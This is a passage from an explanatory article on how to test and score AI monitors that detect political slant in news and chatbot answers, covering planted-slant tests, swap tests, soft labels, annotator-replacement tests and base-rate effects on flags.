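The 20 false alarms may help explain the gap if the monitor also labels the direction of the slant. If it labels nearly all of them pro-A, its midpoint is probably in the wrong place, and a different threshold for each side might help. If it labels half of them pro-A and half pro-B, it may not recognise some of the ways a text can favour B, which is harder to fix.

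Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, ran such a test on 60 short English news articles. Without adding or removing facts, a language model, GLM-5.2, separately changed each article's evaluative words, which people its sentences made prominent, and the order of its information. Each kind of edit came in three strengths, which made 540 edited articles. Half the edits favoured a person or group in the story and half did the opposite. Three other models then looked for a problem in each article and named its type and direction if they found one.

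| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 22% | 23% | 53% |
| Correct direction and type of edit | 13% | 13% | 31% |
| False alarms on unedited articles | 17% | 25% | 75% |

Kimi did best on the edited articles, but it also flagged three-quarters of the unedited ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the unedited articles came from real news and could already have been slanted. All three models were best at detecting changes in wording. DeepSeek never correctly identified a change in who was prominent. Stronger edits were easier to detect, and accuracy on direction was 9 to 16 percentage points higher for the heaviest edits than for the lightest.

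These results suggest that a monitor could do well on loaded words and still miss much of the slant that comes from emphasis. Liu does not report favourable and unfavourable edits separately, so the results don't show whether the models detected one kind better than the other. The test also doesn't cover omission, because every edit had to keep all the facts.

*Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024) also describes a way to plant omissions. Tohidi and Haider collected factual sentences from real coverage of a rise in American interest rates in March 2023. They had GPT write some articles from 16 positive facts and others from 16 negative ones. They varied the tone and the choice of quotations separately. They used the articles in an experiment on readers, but a team could test a monitor on the same kind of article. To test whether the monitor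 could detect what was missing, the team would have to give it the full list of facts or several articles on the event.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, ran a much smaller check on three models that they used as judges. The judges scored one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. These scores clearly separate the three answers, but they put the balanced one left of centre. Khetan and Khetan attribute this to the judges, but with only one balanced answer in the test, the answer itself may have leaned slightly left.

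A monitor that registers shifts in one direction more fully than in the other can distort research that looks only at changes in its scores. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studies how far chatbots shift their political answers in response to what users reveal about themselves. Three judge models score each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers subtract the score of a baseline answer. They assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions, so subtracting removes it. But if a judge scored a four-point shift to the left as four points and a four-point shift to the right as only two, chatbots that adapted equally to everyone would seem to adapt more to left-wing users.

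### Paired completion

Angus and O’Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, used planted viewpoints to test a method that doesn't ask a model for a judgment at all. Their method starts with a few sentences that express each side's view. It places a sentence from side A before the text in question and calculates how probable a language model finds the text as a continuation. It then does the same with a sentence from side B and compares the results:

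Δ = log P(text | A) − log P(text | B)

A positive Δ means the text fits better after A. Suppose a model gives a sentence about shelved flats a log-probability of −46 after "Rent caps protect families" and −43 after "Rent caps stop new building". Then Δ is −3, and the sentence is about 20 times as likely after the second opening (e³ ≈ 20). A text that is simply unusual does not get an extreme score, because the same text appears in both calculations.

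To test the method, Angus and O'Neill had a language model write opposing views on dog ownership, climate change, domestic violence and misogyny, then write sentences that a believer in each view might say. They had found that features of real texts other than their content could reveal the viewpoint. For example, misogynistic texts tended to be short and abrupt while texts supporting equality were longer, and models in early tests picked up on length. The synthetic sentences were therefore meant to match in length, tone and complexity. Anyone planting slant in news articles should take the same precaution, because otherwise a monitor could score well by detecting which articles are longer.

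The best versions of paired completion had an F1 score of about 0.90 on the three serious topics. F1 combines the share of A's texts that a method finds with the share of its A labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Asking GPT-4 directly scored slightly higher, about 0.93, but cost more. On 450 real tweets about immigration, which two trained people had labelled by consensus, paired completion's average F1 fell to between 0.43 and 0.65, depending on the kinds of frames compared.

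Some of the tweet comparisons were much finer than those in the synthetic test, so the fall in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the synthetic test was too easy. The lowest score, 0.09, came from separating tweets that presented immigrants as victims of global poverty from tweets about their suffering and hardship. The method did much better when the frames differed more. Angus and O'Neill still recommend that experts check a sample of the synthetic texts.

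They also measured whether each method's errors favoured one side, by comparing the share of A's texts that it labelled B with the share of B's texts that it labelled A. By this measure, the best versions of paired completion were significantly less biased than the best prompts, including those for GPT-4. But the synthetic sentences state a viewpoint fairly openly. A news report that favours a side only through the order of its facts would be a harder test.

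### Who wrote the slant, and who sees it

A writer may intend a report to favour tenants, but readers may not see it that way. Some may find an evicted family's story manipulative and sympathise with the landlord, while others may not notice that builders' objections come last. It seems harsh to count it as an error when a monitor misses an edit that no reader would notice.

A team can address this by showing readers two versions of a report and asking which is more favorable to tenants. As with the three editors, people who disagree about what is balanced may still agree on the comparison. However, the test then depends partly on human agreement again, and a team that keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees will be testing the monitor on obvious slant.

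Slant written by a model may also be easy for a similar model to detect. GPT-4 got the best results on Angus and O'Neill's synthetic texts, which it had written, but it was also the strongest model they tested, which could explain the result. In Liu's study, the writer and the readers were models from different companies, and the readers did poorly, so slant written by a model isn't always easy to detect. A team should still use texts by people and by several models, and check whether its monitor does better on texts written by similar models.

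Model-written texts can also have a slant that nobody planted. The Next Web (2026) describes research from Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in which models polished social media posts on contested topics. Even when told to keep the original meaning, the models shifted the posts' positions, and different systems shifted them in the same direction, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty.

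A shared tilt of this kind could produce the results in the example of 200 events even if the monitor were unbiased. If the model that wrote the texts slanted them all towards A, the pro-A versions would be blatant and the pro-B versions mild, so the monitor would flag more of the pro-A versions. Before concluding that the monitor is biased, the team should check that the two versions of each event contain equally strong edits.

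The neutral versions need checking too. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries by people and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing. Asking a model to remove slant from an existing article may not work. Liu asked the three models to rewrite the edited articles with as little framing as possible, and they reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the planted edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, about 93 percent of the edits remained. A rewrite could perhaps be fair without undoing those edits, but these results give little reason to assume that it is neutral.

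### Swapping the sides

In a swap test, researchers exchange the two sides in a text and check whether the monitor's score changes sign but stays the same size. They don't need to know the correct score for either version. On a scale from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican), an article criticising a Democratic senator for missing votes might score +3. The same article about a Republican senator should score −3. If the scores are +4 and −2, their average is +1 instead of 0, which suggests that the monitor puts both articles one point too far right.

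The swap must not change the facts in a way that matters. Swapping tenants and landlords in the evictions report would produce a landlord who loses his home because he can't pay a rent increase. Swapping the parties in an article about abortion could have Republicans campaigning for abortion rights. If the scores then failed to mirror each other, the monitor might only have responded to a false or very strange story. Swaps work best with invented politicians or with conduct equally plausible on either side, such as missing votes.

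In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a swap test of sentiment, which is simpler than slant. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models then judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. The researchers left out sentences that would be misleading with a different name, such as one that calls its subject "US President".

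They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is 0 if a model gives a sentence the same label for every name and rises as the labels become more mixed. If a model called a sentence positive for half the names and neutral for the other half, the entropy would be 1 bit. Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the models gave more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative ones to right-wing and far-right politicians. Larger models had stronger biases.

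Replacing the real names with plausible invented ones made the models more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. A team could do the same before a monitor scores an article, but this would remove context the monitor might need, such as the fact that a supposedly independent expert works for one of the parties.

Swapping party names raises a similar problem. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's experiment on party names with language models in place of human coders. An earlier version of their study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), reports that models rated a statement more positively when it carried the name of the Greens or the centre-left party, and more negatively when it carried the name of the centre-right or far-right party. Only the names of parties at the extremes affected the human coders' ratings.

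The models seem to have relied on party names more than people did. A party's name can help a reader interpret a vague sentence, so the fairest tests swap party names in sentences that should be clear without them.

A grader that compares two answers needs a slightly different check. Phan and colleagues' grader scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 2 and identifies the favoured side. If a team swaps the treatment the two sides receive, the score should stay the same and the favoured side should change. Anthropic's paired requests also swap sides, but they test the chatbot rather than the grader.

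A swap test can show that a monitor treats the sides differently, but a monitor that gave every article a score of 0 would pass any such test. To learn whether a monitor detects slant at all, a team also needs to test it on texts with planted slant.

### Outlets with known leanings

A working monitor should score articles from left-wing outlets further left, on average, than articles from right-wing ones. Haider and colleagues compared their monitor's average lean score for each of ten publishers with two earlier rankings, based on what audiences read and on labels from the public. The monitor's averages accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation (R²) in one ranking and 97.6 percent in the other.

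These are very good results, but it's fairly easy to get a high figure with ten outlets. If the outlets were evenly spaced from left to right, a program that only sorted them into a left half and a right half would account for 76 percent of the variation. Each outlet's average also covers thousands of articles, so random errors mostly cancel out. A monitor could therefore rank the outlets almost perfectly and still be unreliable on a single article.

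Differences between outlets may also reflect what they cover. *The Wall Street Journal* ranked as the most neutral of the ten, although many people consider it conservative. Haider and colleagues think this is probably because it publishes so much about business and the economy, topics that tend to be less partisan. Comparing articles about the same event would be a stricter test of framing.

The comparison becomes circular if the monitor recognises the source. A language model has probably been trained on many *Breitbart* articles and many descriptions of the outlet as right-wing. It could score an article as right-leaning because of that reputation, and its scores would then match the earlier rankings without measuring anything in the text. Haider and colleagues withhold the publisher's name, as Budak and colleagues did for half of their human judges. But a model might still recognise an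 outlet from its style, its usual subjects or a columnist's name. GPT-4's success at identifying politicians' parties from single tweets suggests that a few sentences can be enough.

A team could check for this by asking the model to guess each article's source, then comparing the results for articles it identified correctly with the results for the rest. The team could also attach false outlet names to some articles and see whether the scores change. News agency reports would be useful too, because outlets on both sides sometimes print the same text, which should get the same score whoever publishes it.

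With those precautions, a known-group test can show that a monitor's average scores track differences in slant between outlets, even if coders can't agree about individual articles. The earlier rankings may misplace the centre in the same way as the monitor, so the test can't establish what counts as neutral.

### Effects on readers

If slant matters because it changes people's minds, articles that a monitor flags should change readers' minds more than articles it passes. A team could test this by randomly giving each reader either a flagged or an unflagged version of a report, with the same facts in both, as in the example of the 3,000 residents.

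Such experiments need many readers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 percent, a team would need about 1,560 people per version. A team can run experiments of this size for a few reports but not for everything its monitor checks.

Planted slant sometimes changes readers' views. In Tohidi and Haider's pilot study of the interest-rate articles, reading one article with slightly selective facts or slightly slanted framing significantly changed readers' views of the subject, and negative articles had more effect than positive ones. Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Public controversy and citizens' attitude formation about animal research* reports three experiments in which some readers saw news containing an expert's critical statement. The statement explained about 7 percent of the variation in overall acceptance of animal research in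 the first experiment, 2 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third.

The effect may also depend on whether the claim is true. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about claims that a model had rewritten in emotional, authoritative and other styles. The style affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. Slanted framing uses true statements, so a monitor could correctly identify it in articles that barely change what anyone believes.

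In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether removing slant from opinion headlines made conservatives more receptive to them. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet, including some in which a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words made no difference to how much the readers trusted the headlines, thought they told the whole story or were willing to consider their perspective. In a second experiment, the model changed the framing of the issue as well as the words, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures.

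A monitor that mostly detects loaded words might therefore flag the feature that matters least to these readers. But trusting a headline differs from agreeing with it, and loaded words may have other effects.

Feroz and Kunst also had six language models simulate the Republican readers. All six predicted that the milder words would improve the ratings, but real readers' ratings did not improve. Simulated readers would make these experiments much cheaper, but relying on them in this case would have meant recommending a change that had no measurable effect.

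## How can a monitor be scored when the human judgments are divided?

Suppose ten coders read the construction report and six call it slanted. One monitor estimates the chance that it is slanted at 0.9, and another at 0.6. A majority vote makes "slanted" the gold label, so both monitors count as correct, and the first looks better because it is more confident. If the team instead keeps the coders' 60 percent as a soft label, the second monitor's estimate is exactly right and the first monitor's estimate is too high.

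Squared error, the square of the gap between a monitor's answer and the reference, shows the reversal:

| Reference | Monitor at 0.9 | Monitor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label (1) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Soft label (0.6) | 0.09 | 0 |
| One of the ten coders, picked at random | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The majority label rewards answers close to 1 even though four coders disagreed, so a team that tunes its monitor this way will get one whose answers don't show when coders disagree. The soft label rewards a monitor for predicting how many coders will object. The last row ranks the monitors in the same order as the soft label, but its lowest possible error is 0.24 because no single answer can match all ten coders when they disagree.

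The two monitors may also be estimating different probabilities. The 0.9 could be the chance that most readers would call the report slanted, and the 0.6 the chance that any one reader would. Both could be correct, so a team should decide which probability it wants before scoring the monitors. Ten coders are also a small sample. If six of them say "slanted", the share among all similar coders could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent, so an error of exactly 0 is partly luck.

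The choice of reference can change a score considerably. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier of toxic comments that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its score was 0.73 when the labels of people outside the majority also counted.

### Learning the spread of answers

Since 2021, researchers have run competitions called Learning with Disagreements, in which teams train models on coders' differing labels instead of a majority vote. For each text, the organisers calculate the share of coders who gave each answer. Teams train a model to predict those shares, and the organisers measure how far its predictions are from the coders' answers on new texts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether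 one sentence follows from another. None of these tasks covers slant, though judgments of irony also depend heavily on the reader.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which can be hard to interpret. Lower scores are better, but a perfect prediction for a text that splits coders six to four scores 0.67, while a prediction of 0.9 for a text that everyone called slanted scores 0.11. The 2025 organisers switched to distances that are 0 for any perfect prediction. For unordered labels, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The first monitor's distance would be 0.6, since its prediction is 0.3 too high on "slanted" and 0.3 too low on "not slanted".

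For ratings on a scale, a monitor can be scored by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If half the coders score an article −3 and half score it −2, predicting that everyone will say −2 gives a distance of 0.5, while predicting that everyone will say +3 gives 5.5.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. On irony, the best distance was 0.42, a modest improvement on the 0.52 scored by a baseline that gave every text the same spread of answers. A second task was to predict each coder's own answers. On irony, which had 506 coders, the winning team was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for the baseline. No other team did significantly better than the baseline.

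Teams did much better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled the texts. But those coders had also written explanations of their labels, which the leading systems used and which a monitor would not have for future news stories.

The three teams that best predicted soft labels all predicted each coder's label first and then pooled the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by showing a language model examples of how each coder had labelled other texts. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing coders' nationality and ethnicity. For predicting how a coder will judge slant, their earlier labels on housing stories might likewise be more useful than their party.

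Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every coder in the test had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore show that models can partly predict the judgments of coders they were trained on, but a newspaper wants to know about readers who have never labelled anything.

### Choosing the jury

Gordon and colleagues also predict individual coders' judgments, but they let the user decide whose predicted judgments count. Their system learns how each person in a dataset labels comments. The user then sets the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, or a certain number of people from each party. The system picks coders who fit, predicts their votes on a new comment and combines them. It repeats this with other matching coders and shows how the jurors split. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

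In a test with 18 moderators of online communities, the share of non-white people in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' judgments was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

The method makes the choice of jury explicit, whereas in a majority vote the jury is whoever the team happened to hire. However, whoever chooses the jury can often choose the verdict. In the earlier example of two camps, the left-leaning coders flagged 20 articles that the right-leaning coders did not. A jury of twelve with seven left-leaning members would flag all 20, and one with five would flag none. Gordon and colleagues defend their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

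Scoring a monitor against a predicted jury is also risky, because the jurors' votes come from another model. If that model wrongly predicts how landlords read housing stories, a monitor that gets their reading right will lose points. A dataset without any landlords can't supply landlord jurors.

### Could the monitor take a coder's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model could replace one of the coders. At least three people must label the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

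A researcher sets one coder aside and checks, for each text, whether that coder or the model agrees more closely with the remaining coders. Suppose that on 200 articles the model does better on 30, the coder does better on 40, and they tie on 130. Ties count for both, so the model scores 80 percent (160 articles) and the coder scores 85 percent (170 articles).

Because models are cheaper than people, the test allows a model to score somewhat below a human coder. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled coders and 20 for experts. If the coders in the example are skilled, the model has an allowance of 15 points and trails by five. A statistical test shows that the gap is unlikely to be as large as the allowance, so the model wins against this coder. The researcher repeats the comparison for every coder, correcting for the number of comparisons, and the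 model passes if it wins at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets. One contained the yes/no questions about climate coverage that Frermann and colleagues had put to four trained coders. Five of the six models passed on those questions, and four of the five beat every coder. This is encouraging for monitors that look for frames, although the questions were not about which side an article favoured.

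The test gives a monitor no credit for recognising that coders disagree. The paper proves that for labels such as "slanted" and "not slanted", a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible result. For numerical scores, the ideal answer is the coders' average. If half the coders gave an article −4 and half gave it +4, the ideal monitor would give it 0, a score that no coder gave.

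A model can also pass because the coders are weak. Calderon and colleagues warn against deliberately choosing weak coders and ask researchers to report how well the coders agreed.

A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works when different people have labelled different texts. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, a model can pass only if disagreement rises by no more than 10 percent. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, models passed in 35 percent of cases, or 47 percent when each used its best prompt. None passed on a dataset about persuasion.

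A partisan monitor could pass this test too. In the example of two camps, if one randomly chosen label on each article is replaced with the label of a monitor that copies the left-leaning pair, alpha among all four coders rises from 0.37 to about 0.45. A monitor that copied the right-leaning pair would raise alpha by the same amount, so both would pass, although they disagree with each other on 40 articles.

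Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately within each group when a model is supposed to represent all of them. They did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Separate tests need at least three labels per text from each group, so they quickly become expensive. They also can't reveal a mistake that the model shares with the people in every group.

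### When two answers are both reasonable

All these methods usually start with answers from coders who had to choose only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that requiring a single answer loses information when a coder finds more than one reasonable.

Suppose three of the ten coders think the construction report can only be called slanted, two think it can only be called not slanted, and five would accept either answer. If those five must choose, the total who say "slanted" could be anything from three to eight, so the six-to-four split could be one such result. Eight of the ten would accept "slanted" and seven would accept "not slanted", so whichever answer a monitor gives, most of the coders would accept it.

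Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. A team then counts how many raters selected each answer and sets a threshold for action. For example, an editor might want to review any report for which at least half the coders selected "slanted" as a reasonable answer. The team can then test whether the monitor would send the same reports for review, and whether it overestimates or underestimates their number. On a yes/no question, a "maybe" option would collect the same information if raters were told to use it when both answers are reasonable.

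One study compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model that scored best under the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one the study selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. A person and a model can share the same doubts about a comment but choose different answers, which the usual method counts as an error by the model.

Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues also model how a rater gets from the answers they find reasonable to the one they choose. Their model allows for lapses of attention and for tie-breaking, but assumes that neither depends on who the rater is. That assumption is doubtful for slant. If tenants who find both answers reasonable for the construction report choose "slanted", and landlords who find both reasonable choose "not slanted", the correction will be wrong for both groups. Asking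 each coder for every answer they find reasonable avoids the tie-breaking assumption.

### A range for the whole collection

Sometimes a team needs to know only how many texts in a collection are slanted. Nakamura and colleagues, whose experiments found that people and models tend to disagree on the same texts, propose reporting a range that leaves ambiguous texts undecided:

lowest share = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ

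highest share = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

N is the number of texts. Aᵢ is 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and Yᵢ is 1 if a coder or model labelled it slanted. The first formula counts every ambiguous text as not slanted, and the second counts them all as slanted. If 150 of 1,000 texts are clearly slanted and 250 are ambiguous, the share of slanted texts is between 15 and 40 percent.

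A team can estimate how many of 1,000 texts are ambiguous without having people check them all. Several models label every text, and the team provisionally counts a text as ambiguous if the labels differ. People then review a random sample to correct the count. Suppose the labels differ on 200 texts. In a random sample of 100, they differ on 20, but people judge 25 to be ambiguous. Each sampled text represents ten in the collection, so the corrected estimate is 200 + 10 × (25 − 20) = 250.

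A team could treat a monitor's accuracy the same way. If the monitor is right on 700 of the 750 clear texts, it is 93 percent accurate on those. Its accuracy on the whole collection is between 70 and 95 percent, depending on how many of its answers on the ambiguous texts count as right.

The range reflects the dispute, but it may be too wide to use. If one newspaper's share is between 15 and 40 percent and another's is between 30 and 55, nobody can say which has more slanted articles. The basic formula also assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. Reviewers who share an outlook may see no ambiguity in a text that would divide other people, which makes the range too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues advise calling a text ambiguous whenever reviewers can't rule out another defensible label, because it is safer for the range to be too wide than too narrow.

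### How many coders

Adding coders makes an average score more stable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two British psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of coders and r is the reliability of a single coder's scores, defined as their expected correlation with another coder's scores. A panel can be quite reliable even when its individual coders are not. If r is 0.4, a panel of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77, and a panel of ten has a reliability of about 0.87.

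The formula treats everything the coders share as signal, including a common lean. Suppose 25 percent of the variation in one coder's scores comes from the slant the team wants to measure, 15 percent from an outlook all the coders share, such as sympathy for tenants, and 60 percent from personal quirks and mistakes. Two such coders correlate at 0.4. Averaging five of them reduces the variation from quirks and mistakes from 60 to 12, while slant stays at 25 and the shared outlook at 15. Reliability is 40/52, or 0.77, as the formula predicts, but slant accounts for only 25/52 of the variation, or 48 percent. Even an unlimited number of these coders would raise slant's share to only 62.5 percent.

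### Which coders

A panel's composition can also determine the soft label. If six tenants call the construction report slanted and four landlords say it isn't, the soft label is 0.6. With four tenants and six landlords who held the same views, it would be 0.4. Reporting that all the tenants and none of the landlords called the report slanted describes the disagreement better than either average.

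One person is rarely enough to represent a political group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgments of whether YouTube comments on American cable news were offensive. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among independents. Republicans agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with everyone else. Slant may divide people differently from offensiveness, but a team shouldn't assume that one Republican's judgments represent those of other Republicans.

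The raters also guessed how members of other political groups would answer. Independents predicted each party's answers better than members of the other party did. A team that cannot recruit enough people from one party might therefore ask independents to predict that party's answers. But even independents' guesses about Republicans agreed only modestly with Republicans' own answers (an alpha of 0.35 between the groups' majority answers).

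Simulated coders would be even cheaper. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o take on partisan roles and rate how Fox News and MSNBC transcripts portrayed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Simulated coders from the same party agreed more than those from different parties. That makes the simulation plausible, but it could exaggerate the differences between real partisans. The simulated Republicans in the headline experiments also did not represent real ones well.

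The right panel also depends on what the score is for. A team that wants to know whether a newspaper's readers will think a report is slanted should sample those readers, whatever their training. If the team wants to know whether a report breaks a written rule, it needs people who have learned the rule, and it can give less weight to what everyone else thinks.

### When the spread records prejudice

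A soft label keeps minority views, whether they come from prejudice or careful judgment. Suppose a newspaper reports on a mosque's planning application and gives the imam and the objecting neighbours equal space. Four of ten coders call the report slanted because they think newspapers shouldn't quote imams. The soft label is 0.4, and a monitor that predicts 0.4 gets a perfect score. A developer who trains the monitor on many such labels will teach it to treat quoting Muslims as a sign of slant.

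A majority vote would give the better answer here, but only because six coders didn't share the prejudice. If six had objected to the imam, the gold label would be "slanted". Both methods use only the coders' answers, so neither separates good reasons from bad ones.

One remedy is to ask coders for their reasons as well as their labels. The inference dataset in the 2025 competition came from a project in which four people labelled each item and explained their choices, then judged in a second round whether each label and explanation were valid together. A team studying slant could do the same, and remove labels whose reasons contradict the codebook before calculating the soft label. The coders who objected to the imam would have to give that as their reason, and a codebook rule that a speaker's religion is not evidence of slant would exclude their labels.

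This takes more work, and it gives the reviewers who judge the reasons some of the power that soft labels were meant to take from the majority. Coders who share a prejudice may also approve one another's reasons, so at least some reviewers should come from outside the panel.

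## What should an overseer do with a flag that people dispute?

Suppose a company runs a monitor on a million chatbot answers, of which 1,000 are slanted. The monitor catches 90 percent of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It will flag 900 slanted answers and 19,980 fair ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags will be right.

If 30 percent of the million answers were slanted, the same monitor would produce 270,000 correct flags and 14,000 false ones, so 95 percent of its flags would be right. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of all texts that are slanted. A team that tests its monitor on a set in which half the texts are slanted will therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags are right in daily use, if slant is rare there.

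A second monitor can help by checking the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 400 of the false ones, so two-thirds of the confirmed flags would be right. But models often make the same errors, as Sobhy's three models seemed to do with loaded vocabulary, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

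These figures also rely on the assumption that every answer is either slanted or fair. Suppose people review 100 flags, agree that 4 are right and 66 are wrong, and disagree about the other 30. Then between 4 and 34 percent of the flags are right, depending on whose standard of balance the overseer adopts.

### What a low rate leaves open

If a monitor flags only 100 answers in a million, it can't have raised more than 100 false alarms. But the million answers could include 1,000 slanted ones that it missed, or 100,000. A monitor that never flagged anything would give a rate of zero. Similarly, OpenAI's estimate of under 0.01 percent limits how many false alarms there could be, but it doesn't show how much slant the grader missed.

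To find misses, people have to read answers that the monitor passed. In the first example, 100 slanted answers remain among about 979,000 unflagged ones, or roughly one in 10,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 of these at random would probably find none, and could then conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which would still allow for almost 1,000 missed answers. Planting slanted answers among the real ones takes much less work, but it measures misses only for the kinds of slant the team thought to plant.

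### Three uses of a score

An overseer might use a monitor to track one model over time, to compare several models, or to act on a single text. Each use needs a different kind of validity.

| Use | What must be true | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking one model | The monitor makes the same errors each month | Someone updates the monitor or changes the mix of questions |
| Comparing models | The monitor makes the same errors on every model | The grader prefers the style of a related model |
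| Acting on one text | The score is right for that text, under a standard the overseer can defend | Random error, a lean in the monitor, or a dispute about balance |

Tracking slant over time seems the easiest, because a constant bias doesn't affect the trend, but when slant is rare the monitor has to stay very stable. In the first example, the monitor flags 20,880 answers. It would flag 21,760 if the number of slanted answers doubled, and 21,879 if slant stayed the same but the false-alarm rate rose from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. From the count alone, an overseer could not tell which had happened. A team can guard against this by rescoring a fixed set of old answers whenever the monitor changes.

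Comparing models requires more than a grader whose errors stay constant. Command-A, for example, rated its own answers as more even-handed than other graders did, so it would be a poor choice for ranking itself against other models.

Acting on a single text is the most demanding use, because the errors have no chance to cancel out.

### A good ranking and a bad verdict

We can think of a monitor's score as a sum:

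score = slant + shared lean + random error

The shared lean is the error the monitor adds to every text's score, such as one point to the right. Averaging the scores of n texts divides the typical random error by √n but leaves the lean unchanged.

Suppose the lean is one point to the right on the scale from −5 to +5, and the random error on each article has a standard deviation of two points. Over 400 articles, the random error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. Two newspapers whose true averages are −1 and 0 will score very close to 0 and +1. The monitor correctly ranks them and measures the gap between them, but it classifies the left-leaning paper as neutral and the neutral paper as right-leaning.

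The monitor is worse at judging single articles. If it flags scores at least three points from zero, and its random errors follow a bell curve, it will flag about 16 percent of perfectly balanced articles as leaning right and about 2 percent as leaning left. Haider and colleagues' near-perfect ranking of ten publishers therefore does not justify reprimanding a reporter over one story. Adding monitors with the same lean would not help, just as adding like-minded coders makes a panel more reliable without changing its shared outlook.

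Even the ranking is reliable only if the monitor's lean is the same for every source. If the monitor's scores skew further right on housing stories than on others, a newspaper that covers housing heavily will seem further right than it is.

### Handling the dispute

Suppose the monitor flags the evictions report and the reporter objects. The dispute is easier to handle if the monitor gives the frame and the verdict separately. It could first list what anyone can check: the report opens with an evicted family, puts the terms of the cap in the fourth paragraph and gives builders one sentence. It could then name the frame, that tenants are losing their homes. Last, it could give the verdict and the rule behind it, such as "slanted towards tenants, if both sides should get equal space". The reporter can reject that rule without disputing the rest, and the editor can ask for a builder's view without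 deciding whether the report was slanted.

One objection is that a busy editor will read only the verdict. Another is that the choice of which features to list already reflects a standard of fair coverage. For example, a monitor that records how much space builders got, but not whether their claims were true, makes equal space look more important than evidence.

Some flags need people to decide them, but people can't read them all. At five minutes per answer, a panel of six would need about 10,400 hours of work to review the 20,880 flags. The panel could concentrate on texts that several models, or a few first readers with different politics, disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues found that experts also disagree more about such texts, which supports this approach. But models with the same lean will give the same wrong answer, so the panel should also see a random sample of the unanimous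 flags. The panel's members should differ in ways that matter to the subject, which for the rent cap means including both tenants and landlords.

The team can then publish how often each political group rejects the monitor's flags, counting flags for left-wing and right-wing slant separately. An overall rejection rate can hide the reason for the disputes. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds of flag, and left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers each reject 40 percent of the total. If each group rejects 60 percent of the flags for slant toward its own side and 20 percent of the others, the reviewers may be defending their own side. If both groups reject 60 percent of the flags for left-wing slant and 20 percent of the flags for right-wing slant, the monitor is probably too quick to flag left-wing slant.

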